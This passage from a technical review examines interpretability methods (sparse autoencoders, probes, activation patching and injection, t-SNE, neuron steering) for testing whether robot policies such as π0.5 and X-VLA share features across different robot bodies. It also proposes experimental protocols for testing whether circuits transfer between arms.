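Ahmed and colleagues' naming rule offers a way to check for this. They fixed a list of concepts before examining any activations and named a feature only if the name met minimum levels of precision and recall, including on held-out episodes. Precision is the share of the feature's activations in which the concept is true, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences in which the feature is active. A researcher could name features using A's episodes and use B's as the held-out set.

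A shared dictionary can also make a shared direction look specific to each robot. Let u be the direction for "gripper near the cup" and v a constant marker for robot B, both of length 1 and at right angles. Near a cup, the relevant part of the activation is u on A and u + v on B. The SAE can represent u + v in two ways:

- with the separate features u and v, at a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2
- with one feature that points along u + v, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41

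The sparsity penalty depends on total strength, so it is lower for the combined feature. The SAE would then have separate "near the cup" features for A and B, although the trunk represents the quantity along the same direction on both. Grant and colleagues describe a similar problem, the split-dictionary effect, in SAEs trained on several modalities such as images and text.

Subtracting each robot's average activation before training the SAE would remove v in this example. Researchers can also look for features with similar directions. The cosine between u and the combined feature is about 0.71, which suggests that they overlap.

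Researchers also need to check the SAE's reconstructions on each robot, because an SAE trained mostly on data from A may represent B poorly and miss its features. They can run each robot with the reconstructed activations and see whether it still succeeds at its task.

### Patching between matched scenes

Patching can test for a shared effect without a probe or an SAE. Copying a whole activation from A into B is too crude, because it also copies A's marker and everything else that is specific to A. A better method is to record A in two scenes that differ in only one respect, such as whether the cup is on the left or the right, and add the difference to B's activation:

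h_B + h_A(left) − h_A(right)

Subtracting one of A's activations from the other cancels anything that is the same in both, including a constant marker. In the two-number example, let x be 0.5 when the cup is on the left and −0.5 when it is on the right. The difference, left minus right, is (1, 0). If we add this difference to B's activation when B sees the cup on the right, B outputs −0.5 with separate axes, 0.5 with a shared axis and −1.5 with a reversed one. B goes to the left, where the cup was in A's other scene, only if the axis is shared.

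The scenes also have to come from the same point in the task. Two arms may reach for the cup at different speeds, so at the same time step A could be approaching it while B is grasping it. Researchers should therefore match moments by the phase of the movement or the distance to the object.

The patch may also transfer a position in the wrong coordinate frame. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their injected activations could have encoded either absolute workspace coordinates or coordinates relative to the scene, and they suggest moving the whole simulated world to find out which. With two robots, the position could also be relative to A's base. Placing the two bases at different spots around the table would show whether B moves to the same place on the table or to the same place relative to its own base.

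Patched activations can also be unlike any the robot normally produces, which may make the policy's response hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues measured how far injected activations in π0.5 were from its usual ones, allowing for how much each direction normally varies. At one layer, the average distance was 46.9 for injected activations and 18.0 for ordinary held-out ones. Random vectors of the same length were at least as far away but did not make the robot follow the other task's path, so distance alone can't explain the injection's effect. Random vectors are also a useful control for patches between robots.

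### A protocol for testing a circuit

Testing whether a circuit found on one arm predicts what happens on another requires one set of weights and two arms that do the same tasks in the same surroundings. Otherwise, differences between laboratories could look like differences between arms. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (Sridhar, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboCasa-X, a simulated kitchen benchmark that meets most of these requirements. All its arms use relative hand commands, the same controller and, in the tests, the same camera view.

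Sridhar and colleagues pretrained one model to move objects from the counter to the sink and from the sink to the counter. Two of the arms in the pretraining data, the Kinova3 and the UR5e, carry the same gripper. The pretrained model has one set of weights for both arms and both tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned it separately for each target arm, so the fine-tuned versions would not be suitable for this test.

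Sridhar and colleagues' policies use the same action format for every arm, so to study the effect of separate stems and heads, researchers would have to train a policy that has them on the same recordings. Sridhar and colleagues also trained some versions to predict the hand's future path or the positions of objects, which could encourage shared features. The version that predicts only actions is a better test of whether the arms share features without these extra predictions.

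The test could then proceed as follows:

1. Choose one checkpoint and a set of starting scenes. Run both arms on both tasks in all of them, and reserve some scenes for the final test.
2. Find a circuit using only the Kinova3, and confirm its effect on Kinova3 episodes that played no part in the search.
3. Write down a prediction for the UR5e, using its head and ordinary recordings of it but no interventions on it.
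4. Make the edits and run the controls on the UR5e in the reserved scenes.
5. Repeat the test in the other direction, from the UR5e to the Kinova3.

The prediction should specify the layer, the moment of the edit, and the direction and size of the change in behaviour. For example, deleting the "gripper near the object" feature might be predicted to reduce the share of episodes in which the UR5e closes its gripper from 90% to below 40%, on both tasks. The prediction should also include a change inside the circuit, such as a drop in the feature that makes the gripper close. If the gripper stays open but that feature doesn't drop, the two arms share the effect of the edit but probably not the whole circuit.

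Injecting a random direction of the same length as the feature's shows how much disruption any edit would cause. When Grant and colleagues injected random directions into π0.5, task success fell from 95% to 30% on one set of tasks and from 92% to 0% on another. The robot followed the other task's commands no more often than chance. A drop in success is therefore weak evidence for a particular circuit, and the prediction should be about a specific movement. Ahmed and colleagues used random SAE features of equal magnitude, which may be a stricter control because the policy is more likely to use those directions.

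Edits on the same robot show whether the method works at all. Researchers should apply the Kinova3's direction to the Kinova3 in new scenes, and find a direction on the UR5e to apply to the UR5e. They can then measure transfer as

(E_A − E_R) / (E_B − E_R)

where E_A, E_B and E_R are the effects on the UR5e of the Kinova3's direction, its own direction and random directions. If these change the rate of gripper closing by 40, 50 and 2 percentage points, the result is 38/48, or 0.79. If the UR5e's own direction has no more effect than a random one, the test can't show whether the circuit transfers.

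Researchers also need to fix the scoring rule in advance. Grant and colleagues scored each step by which of two tasks' commands the injected robot's commands resembled more, and left out steps where the two similarities were within 0.05 of each other. That excluded 0.3% of steps on π0.5 but 60.0% on X-VLA, so the treatment of near-ties can change the result considerably. If two robots have different action spaces, their commands may not be comparable, so researchers should compare physical quantities, such as hand movement in centimetres.

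The number of episodes limits the precision of the result. Sridhar and colleagues ran 100 episodes per evaluation. At success rates near 50%, the difference between two such evaluations has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the test could detect a change of 20 points but might miss one of 10. Using the same starting scenes for every condition would probably reduce the noise.

A result for the Kinova3 and the UR5e may not apply to other pairs of robots. The benchmark's third pretraining arm, the IIWA, has a different gripper, so testing it would show whether the circuit still works when the gripper changes as well as the arm.

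## What the activations show about body and task

A limited search in October 2026 found no study that probes the trunks of Octo, CrossFormer or HPT for the robot's identity or compares their activations across robots, though one may exist. Gao and colleagues' survey describes these policies by their input and output modules and by how they adapt to new robots. They add that even the policies' success rates can't be compared directly without fine-tuning, because their data and control interfaces differ.

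The available evidence comes from other models. Only one of the studies discussed here, on π0.5, examined the activations that come out of a shared trunk. Some of the others compared the vectors that enter a shared trunk, and some compared latent actions, which encode the change between two images and which GR00T N1 also learns to predict.

The studies also differ in whether training included a loss that rewards similar vectors for different bodies. Similarity mostly shows that the training worked if it included this loss, and otherwise is evidence of what a network learns on its own from several bodies' data.

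### Identifying the robot from a latent action

In *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision*, Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier can tell two robots apart by their latent actions. One network computes the latent action, and a second uses it to predict a later image or its features. π0 then learns to predict latent actions from the current image and the instruction, and a small decoder for each robot turns them into joint commands.

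The experiment used two simulated two-arm robots, an ALOHA with six joints per arm and a pair of Frankas with seven. Each robot demonstrated three tasks, 50 times per task, and was then tested on the other robot's tasks. For example, ALOHA had to turn a switch, which only the Frankas had demonstrated. A robot could succeed only by using the other robot's demonstrations or what π0 had learned in its own pretraining.

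| What π0 learned to predict | Own tasks | Other robot's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Joint commands in a padded vector | 53.7% | 24.0% |
| Latent actions learned from images alone | 62.7% | 36.0% |
| Latent actions that must also predict the commands | 65.7% | 34.0% |
| Latent actions with a similarity loss on joint movements | 66.0% | 46.0% |
| The same loss on hand movements | 70.3% | 53.0% |
| The same loss on hand movements, also comparing the two robots | 69.3% | 61.3% |

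The similarity loss compares every pair of examples in a batch. Training minimises the sum of (S − S′)², where S is the cosine similarity of the pair's latent actions and S′ is the cosine similarity of their recorded movements. In the version in the last row of the table, the pairs include one example from each robot. If ALOHA and a Franka both move a hand to the left, the loss pulls their latent actions together, so the training objective imposes the alignment in that version.

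Alvarez and colleagues sampled 5,000 latent actions from each robot and trained a small neural network on 80% of them to identify the robot. The classifier was 100% accurate on the remaining 20% for every set of latent actions they tested. They don't list the sets, but they note that some transferred better than others. The classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't explain the differences in transfer.

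The score of 100% is also the highest possible, so it can't show whether one set of codes contains more information about the robot than another. Even a small amount of information about the robot is enough for a perfect score if it is reliable.

The classifier may not have detected the robot's body, because robot and task were confounded, as they often are in Open X-Embodiment. Alvarez and colleagues ran the same test on the recorded hand movements, which have the same format for both robots, and the classifier still reached 77.9%. They note that differences in motion and speed between the tasks could explain this result.

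To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need recordings of both robots doing all six tasks. The simulator's scripted controller can presumably produce them, because it was used in the evaluation to check that each test scene was solvable. Researchers could encode the new recordings with the existing network, train the classifier on four tasks and test it on the other two. If accuracy stayed near 100%, the codes would have to contain information about the robot that doesn't depend on the task.

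### A body label beside shared features

Robots may share the features that represent the task even if a classifier identifies the robot from its body. The two-number trunk from the previous section illustrates this. Robot A's activation is (x, 0), where x is the distance the hand should move to the left. Both robots' movements are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Robot B's activation | Best possible accuracy in identifying the robot | A's probe for x reads on B |
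|---|---|---|
| (x, 0) | 50% | x |
| (x, 1) | 100% | x |
| (0, x) | 100% | 0 |
| (−x, 0) | 50% | −x |

When B's activation is (x, 1), the first number represents the movement exactly as on A, and the second labels the robot. A classifier can always identify the robot, and A's probe also works perfectly on B. When B's activation is (−x, 0), no classifier can identify the robot better than chance, but A's probe gives the wrong direction on B. So a classifier's accuracy in identifying the robot doesn't show whether the robots share a task feature.

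Later layers may still use the label to process the shared feature differently on each robot, as in the previous section's example with the marker m.

The transfer results suggest that the latent actions in Alvarez and colleagues' best versions contain shared task information. ALOHA's decoder trained only on latent actions from ALOHA's recordings. If those for the Frankas' tasks had pointed in entirely different directions from ALOHA's, the decoder probably could not have turned them into useful commands. Latent actions with one part that identifies the robot and another that represents the movement in the same way across robots would explain both the perfect classification and the transfer.

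Shared structure in the codes doesn't guarantee that the policy can use it on another body. Alvarez and colleagues froze their networks and trained only a new decoder for a third robot, a pair of UR5 arms. When they encoded recorded UR5 demonstrations and replayed the decoded commands, the robot rang a bell in 2 of 3 attempts and pressed an alarm clock in 1 of 3. The other two robots managed 3 of 3 and 2 of 3. But when π0 predicted the latent actions from images of the UR5 robot, it failed in all 300 episodes.

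The problem most likely lies in how the policy responds to an unfamiliar robot in its images, though Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't isolate this. Either way, comparing latent-action codes would have missed the problem, because it arose in the policy's own computation.

### Human and robot activations in π0.5

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, examined activations inside the policy. They treated people as another body for π0.5 and fine-tuned it on equal parts human and robot data. No term in the loss rewarded similar activations for human and robot data.

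They repeated this from six starting points. One was a vision-language model with no robot training, and four had trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the scene and task variety available for the target robots. The sixth had also trained on other robots. For each fine-tuned policy, they averaged the first 200 output vectors of the vision-language model's final layer and plotted the averages with t-SNE.

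Without robot pretraining, the human and robot points formed separate groups. The groups overlapped more as pretraining became more diverse. Human data gave no benefit with little or no pretraining, a clear benefit at 75% and 100%, and a larger one after training on other robots.

With full pretraining, adding the human data raised success at tidying a spice rack from 32% to 71% and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. Both tests took place in homes that were not in the robot data. The score for clearing a table with new objects rose from 53% to 63%. Each result is based on 20 to 40 trials.

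Kareer and colleagues conclude that diverse pretraining produces "embodiment-agnostic representations", but they judged the overlap by eye and report no measure of it. The human and robot recordings also showed different scenes or tasks. In the egg task, for example, people sorted eggs by colour, while the robot data only covered packing them. The separation between the groups could therefore partly reflect differences in scene or task rather than body.

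Pretraining probably also improved the policy in many ways, so the overlap may have accompanied better transfer without causing it. The plot also compares people with robots, not one robot with another. Kareer and colleagues tested transfer between robots, and 400 demonstrations by a UR5 helped another arm clear a table, but they didn't report comparing the two arms' activations.

The alignment emerged without a loss designed to produce it, but the researchers had already made the human and robot data similar. They computed a gripper-like pose from the palm and two fingers, expressed human and robot actions as relative movements, and had people repeat tasks in the style of robot demonstrations.

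The egg task provides better evidence of sharing than the plot does. The robot data contained no sorting, and a policy fine-tuned on it alone placed 57% of eggs correctly, which is close to chance. Adding human videos to the fine-tuning raised this to 78%, so the policy must have learned the sorting rule from people and applied it while controlling the robot. The evaluation didn't use π0.5's separate step of writing out a subtask, so the rule affected the predicted movements directly. This shows that something about the task transferred between bodies, but it doesn't identify which features were involved.

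### What a plot of clusters can support

t-SNE, which researchers also used for LAP-3B, X-VLA and CIALLO, arranges points in a plane so that neighbours in the original space stay neighbours. It assigns each pair of points a weight p, which is large for close neighbours, and a corresponding weight q based on their distance in the plane. It then minimises the sum of

p log(p/q)

over all pairs. Distant pairs have a p close to zero and contribute little, so the distance between two clusters in the plot means little. If two robots form separate clusters, most activations have their nearest neighbours on the same robot. If the clusters overlap, many have near neighbours on the other.

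However, neither result shows whether the robots share a particular feature. Suppose 100 directions represent the task, and each varies with a standard deviation of 1 on both robots. Another direction identifies the robot, averaging 0 on robot A and 1 on robot B, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each. The squared distance between two random activations then averages about 200 if they come from the same robot and 201 if they come from different ones. The two robots' activations would be almost completely mixed in the plot, but a classifier that uses the robot direction would almost never be wrong.

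If the label is instead 100 on B, it adds 10,000 to the squared distance between the two robots' activations, and the plot shows two separate clusters even though the robots still share all 100 task directions. Subtracting each robot's average activation before plotting would remove this kind of separation.

Plots also can't show whether a direction has the same meaning on both robots. If B represented x as −x in the two-number trunk, the points would still overlap perfectly.

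Something similar to the large label may occur in real networks. *HARP-VLA* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared videos of people and robots doing the same tasks. In a pretrained vision encoder, the human and robot videos formed visibly separate clusters, and matching videos were often far apart. For each video, the most similar one in the other group was its correct match 43.55% of the time. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 93 pairs, for which guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

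A constant difference between bodies affects the plot but not necessarily the search. Let t represent the content of a video and m a constant that the encoder adds for robots, at right angles to the content. The squared distance from human video i to robot video j is then

‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² + ‖m‖²

The second term is the same for every robot video, so it doesn't change which one is closest. Zhu and colleagues ranked videos by cosine similarity, and the term doesn't change the closest video under that measure either if all the content vectors have equal length.

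If matching videos also show the same objects or table, the search may succeed from the scene alone, even if the encoder doesn't represent the movement.

### Alignment from a loss: HARP-VLA

Zhu and colleagues then trained the vision encoder to bring the two bodies together. Human videos still go through the original, frozen encoder, while robot videos go through a copy with small trainable modules. Let f be the new encoding of a robot video, f₀ the original encoding, and g the encoding of the matching human video. With d as cosine distance and c as a fixed margin, the main term of the alignment loss is

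max(0, c + d(f, g) − d(f₀, g))

The first term reaches zero once the new encoding is closer to the human video, by at least the margin, than the original encoding was. A second term keeps each video closer to its partner than to the average of the others.

They compared several objectives by how often the search found the correct partner and by how well a policy with the frozen encoder did on 18 simulated tasks from the RLBench benchmark:

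| Vision encoder | Correct partner found | Success on RLBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.55% | 37.56% |
| Earlier alignment method (HR-Align) | 45.16% | 39.70% |
| HARP with HR-Align's objective | 53.23% | 35.11% |
| HARP with squared distance | 61.83% | 40.78% |
| HARP, main term only | 74.74% | 43.41% |
| HARP, both terms | 78.50% | 46.59% |

Better alignment across bodies usually came with better policies, but not always. With HR-Align's objective, HARP found the correct partner more often than the original encoder did, but the resulting policy was less successful.

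All the HARP versions used the same data and amount of training, so the differences between them are due to the objective. The gain over the original encoder is harder to interpret, because the new modules also trained on robot videos, which could have helped even without alignment.

HARP also aligns latent actions, by inferring a latent action from one body's video and using it to predict what happens next in the other body's video. In a search among individual movements, the correct partner ranked first 36.29% of the time, compared with 26.62% when training on pairs used only predictions within the same video. This is modest agreement for latent actions that were explicitly trained to match.

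The training takes place before the shared policy learns to act, and the comparisons cover only the vision encoder and the latent actions. They don't show whether the policy's later layers preserve the alignment.

### The same motion on nine humanoids

Zhang, Gu and Zhang (2026) compared robots with one another in *X-WBC*. They used reinforcement learning to train one policy to make nine simulated humanoids, from 118 to 182 cm tall, follow recorded human motions. They rewarded the policy for staying close to those motions.

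The policy can receive the motion in three forms: full human motion capture, the same motion converted to the robot's body, or five points tracked by virtual-reality equipment. Encoders turn each form into a token of 64 numbers. All robots share the encoders for human and virtual-reality input, but each has its own encoder for converted motions. A shared transformer combines the token with the robot's own readings, and a robot-specific decoder outputs the joint commands.

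Training penalises the squared distance between the three tokens for the same motion. To see how well this worked, Zhang and colleagues used one token to search for a match among others and counted how often the closest one was correct:

| Search | Same moment of the motion | Same motion |
|---|---|---|
| Across input sources | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| Across robots | 61.3% | 76.1% |

The paper gives random baselines of 0.17% and 1.04%. These would fit a search among 576 tokens, with six moments from each of 96 motions, but the paper doesn't describe the procedure. It also doesn't report the result of searching with the raw inputs. Those inputs describe the position, orientation and velocity of 14 body parts, and all the robots' versions of a motion come from the same human motion, so the raw inputs may already be similar enough to match.

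Zhang and colleagues interpret the lower scores across robots as a sign that the tokens retain information about each body. A simpler explanation is that the loss compares each robot's token with the human token but not with other robots' tokens. If robot A's token differs from the human token by an error a, and robot B's by an error b, the two robots' tokens differ by a − b. When the errors are unrelated and equally large, this difference is √2 times as long as either error. Matches between robots would therefore be harder to find even if the errors were random and contained no information about the body.

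Researchers could decide between these explanations by averaging each robot's errors over many motions. Random errors would average out to nearly zero, while a constant label for the body would remain.

Removing the alignment loss lowered the success rate on the Unitree H2, one of the largest robots, from 93.22% to 85.68%, while removing the robot-specific modules lowered it only to 88.65%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the readings themselves contain useful information about the body. If so, a shared trunk could form a body label without separate modules for each robot. These tests used the training motions. They compared tokens from before the trunk, so the search results don't show what the trunk does with those tokens.

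### Predicting outputs that bodies have in common

Sridhar and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model to output "behavior-aligned representations", which look similar on any arm, in addition to the robot's actions. These representations were boxes around the relevant objects, short descriptions such as "move left and down", and the path of the hand across the image. The researchers did not align activations or codes.

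On three of the four simulated tasks, these extra outputs improved success by 5% overall when the model trained only on the target robot. When it also trained on other robots, they improved success by 15% with the smaller dataset and 19% with the larger one. On the fourth task, turning on a tap, they helped more without the other robots' data. Of the extra outputs, the hand's path helped most overall.

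The model didn't need to produce the extra outputs while controlling the robot, so their benefit must come from how they changed the weights during training. This makes shared features a plausible explanation. Pretraining on boxes and paths alone also worked better overall than pretraining on robot commands alone, but it didn't help a Panda arm with a gripper that was missing from the pretraining data.

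Sridhar and colleagues measured only task success, not whether the extra outputs made the activations for different arms more alike. To test this directly, one could train models with and without the extra outputs, fit a probe in each for the path of the hand on one arm, and apply it to another arm. Better transfer in the model with the extra outputs would indicate that they had made the activations more alike.

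### When bodies should act differently

Alignment may be less useful when two bodies do the same task in different ways. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* used natural cooking videos, in which people didn't imitate a robot's movements. Its policy, with the separate encoders and decoders described earlier, averaged 41.5% success on six real tasks. A version in which both bodies shared these modules averaged 17.5%, and a policy trained on robot data alone averaged 12.0%.

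The paper also tested EgoBridge, which uses a loss to align human and robot representations and compresses each image to a single vector. EgoBridge reached 16.6%. The paper's own policy reached only 14.7% when it used the same kind of compression without an alignment loss. Most of EgoBridge's shortfall may therefore come from the compression rather than the alignment loss, which seems to have made little difference.

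The people in Kareer and colleagues' recordings moved more like robots than the people in the cooking videos did, so similar activations could more easily lead to movements that suit both people and robots.

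## Whether an intervention found on one robot works on another

Researchers have edited the activations of policies on several kinds of arm, but none of the studies discussed here applied an edit found on one arm to another arm with the same network weights. Instead, the researchers repeated their method on a second robot with different weights and computed a new edit. A limited search also found no such test on Octo, CrossFormer or HPT, though one may exist. The experiments still help predict which edits might carry over, because they show where in the network an edit changes the choice of object or the arm's path or speed.

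### Measuring whether the robot follows the recorded task

In the largest set of experiments, Grant and colleagues used activation injection, replaying activations recorded during task A while the robot did task B. In π0.5, they overwrote the tokens for all 50 actions in the chunk at layers 16 and 17, the last two layers of the action expert. If task B lasted longer than the recording, the policy continued without injection.

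To score the result, they compared the injected robot's action x with the actions a and b from normal runs of A and B:

Δ = cos(x, a) − cos(x, b)

The override rate is the share of cases with a positive Δ, excluding ties (Δ between −0.05 and 0.05). The formula defines the rate over time steps, but the reported confidence intervals fit the number of episodes, so the published rates probably count whole episodes.

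Suppose task A requires a movement to the left, (1, 0), and task B a movement forward, (0, 1). If the robot moves along (0.8, 0.6) after the injection, Δ is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. This counts as an override, even though it also moves forward.

A high override rate therefore doesn't mean that the robot performs task A. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded time steps on π0.5, 87.0% of 54 episodes still counted as following A, compared with 100% in the original order. They also compared whole paths, allowing for differences in timing. The robot's path under injection was closer to A's than to B's in 90.7% of 270 episodes on the LIBERO-Goal tasks, but in only 45.8% of 24 episodes on longer tasks.

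The control with random directions gave rates close to chance. In 50 episodes on π0.5, 22% resembled A, 42% resembled B and the rest were ties. With ties included, half of the episodes were closer to A, and in a repeat with 200 episodes, 45.5% were.

### Why injection at the last layer replays the recording

The 99.6% override rate on π0.5 is largely due to where Grant and colleagues injected the activations. They injected them at layer 17, the action expert's last layer, overwriting the 50 tokens that become actions. After that, B's camera images and instruction can no longer affect the output. Copying Octo's whole readout token after its last layer would have the same effect.

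Like GR00T N1, π0.5 starts from noise and repeatedly adds a predicted direction. If all the predicted directions come from the recording, the result is

action during B = recorded action from A + (new noise − recorded noise)

Grant and colleagues derive this formula in an appendix and confirm it. When they reused the recorded noise, the policy output exactly the recorded action. With new noise, the output was off by 2.18 in one draw and 3.73 in another, although the recorded action had a length of only 1.03. The simulated experiments used new noise, so the robot replayed A's commands with random errors added.

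The high override rate is therefore weak evidence about how π0.5 represents task A. The random control doesn't strengthen that evidence, because random activations at the last layer would produce erratic movements no matter what the policy had learned.

In another test, they blended the live and recorded activations at both layers, with a share α from the recording. Only 4 of 35 episodes followed A at α = 0.25, but 34 of 35 did at α = 0.5. This might suggest that the recorded task dominates even in an equal mixture. However, the blending happens twice. If layer 17 mostly passes on what it receives, the recording's share of the final activations is

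1 − (1 − α)²

which is 0.44 at α = 0.25 and 0.75 at α = 0.5. The robot would then follow A once A makes up more than half of the mixture, with no need for a mechanism that favours the recorded task.

### Results by model

Grant and colleagues tested five VLAs, including OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions. They also tested ACT, which takes no instructions.

| Model | Override rate without ties | With ties |
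|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA, on LIBERO | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (from hand velocity) |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| ACT | No effect | No effect |

The table doesn't show which models are most resistant to injection, because the interventions and measures differed. For example, SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of 78.6% for injection into its action expert and 25.6% for injection into its vision-language model. The 78.6% is the fairer comparison with π0.5. Grant and colleagues also replaced only part of each layer's output on SmolVLA, so some information from the live scene could still get through.

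GR00T N1.5's rate ranged from 33.3% on long tasks to 85.6% on LIBERO-Goal. It was only 6.7% in a comparison that used hand velocities instead of commands and included ties, though that comparison covered fewer episodes. The injection left ACT's output exactly the same, which suggests that later computation didn't use the overwritten activations, so this result isn't evidence that ACT resists injection.

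### Selecting the goal and generating the movement

Grant and colleagues conclude that the vision-language model selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement. On SmolVLA, injection into the action expert typically sent the arm to the wrong place, while injection into the vision-language model left it stalled until time ran out. Probes also recovered much more of the robot's state from the action expert, reaching 0.58 of the best achievable R², compared with 0.13 for the vision-language model.

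The best evidence for the first half of the claim comes from an experiment that restored a missing instruction. Replacing the instruction with filler words cut π0.5's success on the chosen tasks from 139 of 150 episodes to 12. The restoring direction was the average difference between the activations with the true instruction and with the filler. Adding it to the instruction tokens at layer 2 of the vision-language model raised success to 113 of 150. A random direction gave 6 successes, and a direction from another task gave 2.

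Related edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert. The form of the edit varied. On SmolVLA, using a single direction for all instruction tokens never worked, but using a different direction for each token position succeeded in 26 of 50 episodes.

These edits are more informative than injection at the last layer, because the policy still had to locate the object and compute a movement from the live images. However, Grant and colleagues computed each edit from runs with the same robot in the same scene. They also tested the edits only without a real instruction, so we don't know whether the edits could override one.

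Researchers could test this across robots by computing the direction for "put the bowl on the plate" on one arm and adding it while the same network controls another. If the second arm then did the task with the objects in new positions, the two arms would probably share a feature that selects the task.

The evidence that the action expert contains only the movement is weaker. Its activations also contain information from the vision-language model, so injecting them changes both the goal and the movement. A classifier identified the goal with up to 76.4% accuracy from π0.5's vision-language model and up to 66.4% from its action expert, a fairly small difference.

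Goal information in the expert may have little effect on its own. Grant and colleagues found the 20 dimensions of layer 17 that best distinguished the tasks and copied only those from one task into another. In three of five task pairs, the robot still completed the second task every time.

### X-VLA on two simulated arms

On X-VLA, the override rate was 99.8% with LIBERO's simulated Franka but 54.2% with a simulated WidowX, which is close to the 50% that random directions gave on π0.5. From these rates alone, the injected activations seem to control the Franka but hardly affect the WidowX.

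But the large gap may come partly from the scoring. On LIBERO, 60.0% of X-VLA's cases were ties, so the 99.8% rate describes only the other 40%. That is 39.9% of all cases, almost the same as the 39.5% that Grant and colleagues report with ties included, so almost none of the tied cases leaned towards the recorded task. When Grant and colleagues used hand velocity instead of commands, the rate with ties included was 52.8%.

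The rates in the table with the WidowX result are labeled as excluding ties, but Grant and colleagues don't report how many WidowX cases were ties or how many episodes they ran. If ties were rare on the WidowX, the two robots might have followed the recorded task about equally often across all cases, including ties.

They also don't state whether the two tests used the same X-VLA checkpoint. Even with the same trunk weights, the soft prompts and the input and output projections would differ. The scenes, cameras and tasks differed too, so the result can't show that the WidowX's body caused the lower rate.

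At layer 0, a sparse autoencoder trained on X-VLA's LIBERO activations reconstructed them with an R² of 0.99, but reached only 0.34 on WidowX activations. By the middle layers, the R² on WidowX was zero or below, meaning that the reconstructions were no better than always using the average activation.

This doesn't necessarily mean that X-VLA uses different features for the WidowX, because a constant difference between the robots could also lower the R². If every WidowX activation contains a constant vector m that the SAE can't reconstruct, the R² is about

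1 − ‖m‖² / V

where V is the total variance of the activations. If ‖m‖² equals V, the R² is 0 even though the robots share every other direction.

SmolVLA was also tested on two different arms. Its override rate was 52.1% on LIBERO and 12.4% on Meta-World, which simulates a Sawyer arm. But Grant and colleagues used a separate checkpoint for each benchmark, so the weights and tasks changed along with the arm.

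### π0.5 on a real UR10e

For their physical test, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned all of π0.5's weights on 335 demonstrations from a UR10e, an industrial arm. The resulting policy succeeded in 160 of 210 trials across seven tabletop tasks. They then exchanged activations between two of those tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one:

| Activations | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
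|---|---|---|
| Recorded from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| None injected | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the 8 failed attempts to move the toy, the arm first reached for the toy and turned to something else only after failing to grasp it.

Injection clearly works on a second robot, but this was to be expected. Grant and colleagues again overwrote the last layer, this time reusing the recorded noise. By their formula, the policy then outputs exactly the recorded commands, so any robot that could carry out those commands would follow the recorded task.

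When an object was moved by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded position every time because the cameras could no longer influence its commands. This shows that the injected commands don't adapt to the scene, but it isn't evidence that π0.5 itself represents a movement in workspace coordinates.

Without injection, the UR10e policy reached for the object in its new position, so it could evidently use the images to find objects, at least when they moved by this distance.

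Other evidence suggests that π0.5 can depend heavily on familiar positions. Grant and colleagues cite the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, on which π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38% when the objects were moved. They also found that changing the object's name in the instruction had no significant effect on where the hand ended up. These results don't depend on injection at the last layer, but the policies were fine-tuned for simulated tasks and may depend more on familiar positions than the UR10e policy does.

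### Recorded movements on an arm with another base or reach

A movement recorded on one arm is likely to miss its target on another, by an amount that depends on the command format. Suppose arm A's hand starts 30 cm in front of its base and reaches for a cup 50 cm in front of the base. Arm B has the same joints as A, but its links are 30% longer. B's base is 10 cm further back, so the cup is 60 cm from the base, and B's hand starts 35 cm in front of the base.

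| Recorded command | Where B's hand goes, measured from its base | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hand position relative to the base: 50 cm | 50 cm | 10 cm short |
| Hand movement: 20 cm forward | 55 cm | 5 cm short |
| Joint angles that put A's hand at 50 cm | 65 cm | 5 cm too far |

On the UR10e, moving an object by about 1 cm was enough to make the recorded grasp fail, so all three errors would matter.

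The LIBERO policies use hand movements as commands. If the robot always starts from the same pose, replaying those movements leads to the same place on the table, whether or not the policy represents that place. Starting the arm 5 cm to one side would show which is happening, because a replayed path would also end 5 cm to the side.

Software could correct for a different base if it had the positions of both. For example, it could subtract 10 cm from positions on arm A or add 10 cm to those on arm B. But this correction wouldn't let an arm with a 70 cm reach get to a cup 80 cm away. The robot would need another plan, such as asking for help or pulling the cup closer with a tool.

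An edit earlier in the network that changes the policy's target could adapt better to a new robot. If the edit made the policy aim for the cup, later layers could find the cup in the live images, and the new robot's own output head could produce suitable commands. This would work only if the policy represents the cup similarly for both robots.

### Neurons for speed and height

Other researchers changed how the robot moves without replacing the whole movement. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used individual neurons in the transformer's feed-forward layers. Such a layer outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

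f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + fₘ(x)wₘ

Here x is the layer's input, each f(x) is one neuron's activation, and each w is that neuron's fixed output vector. To find out what a neuron represents, they compared its w with the model's vocabulary. If the closest words included "slow", "slowly" and "calmer", they took it to be a neuron for slowness. They then set the activations of several such neurons to a fixed high value while the policy ran.

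This method chooses neurons without using robot recordings, so it avoids the problem that features found in one laboratory's recordings may depend on that laboratory's table, cameras and tasks.

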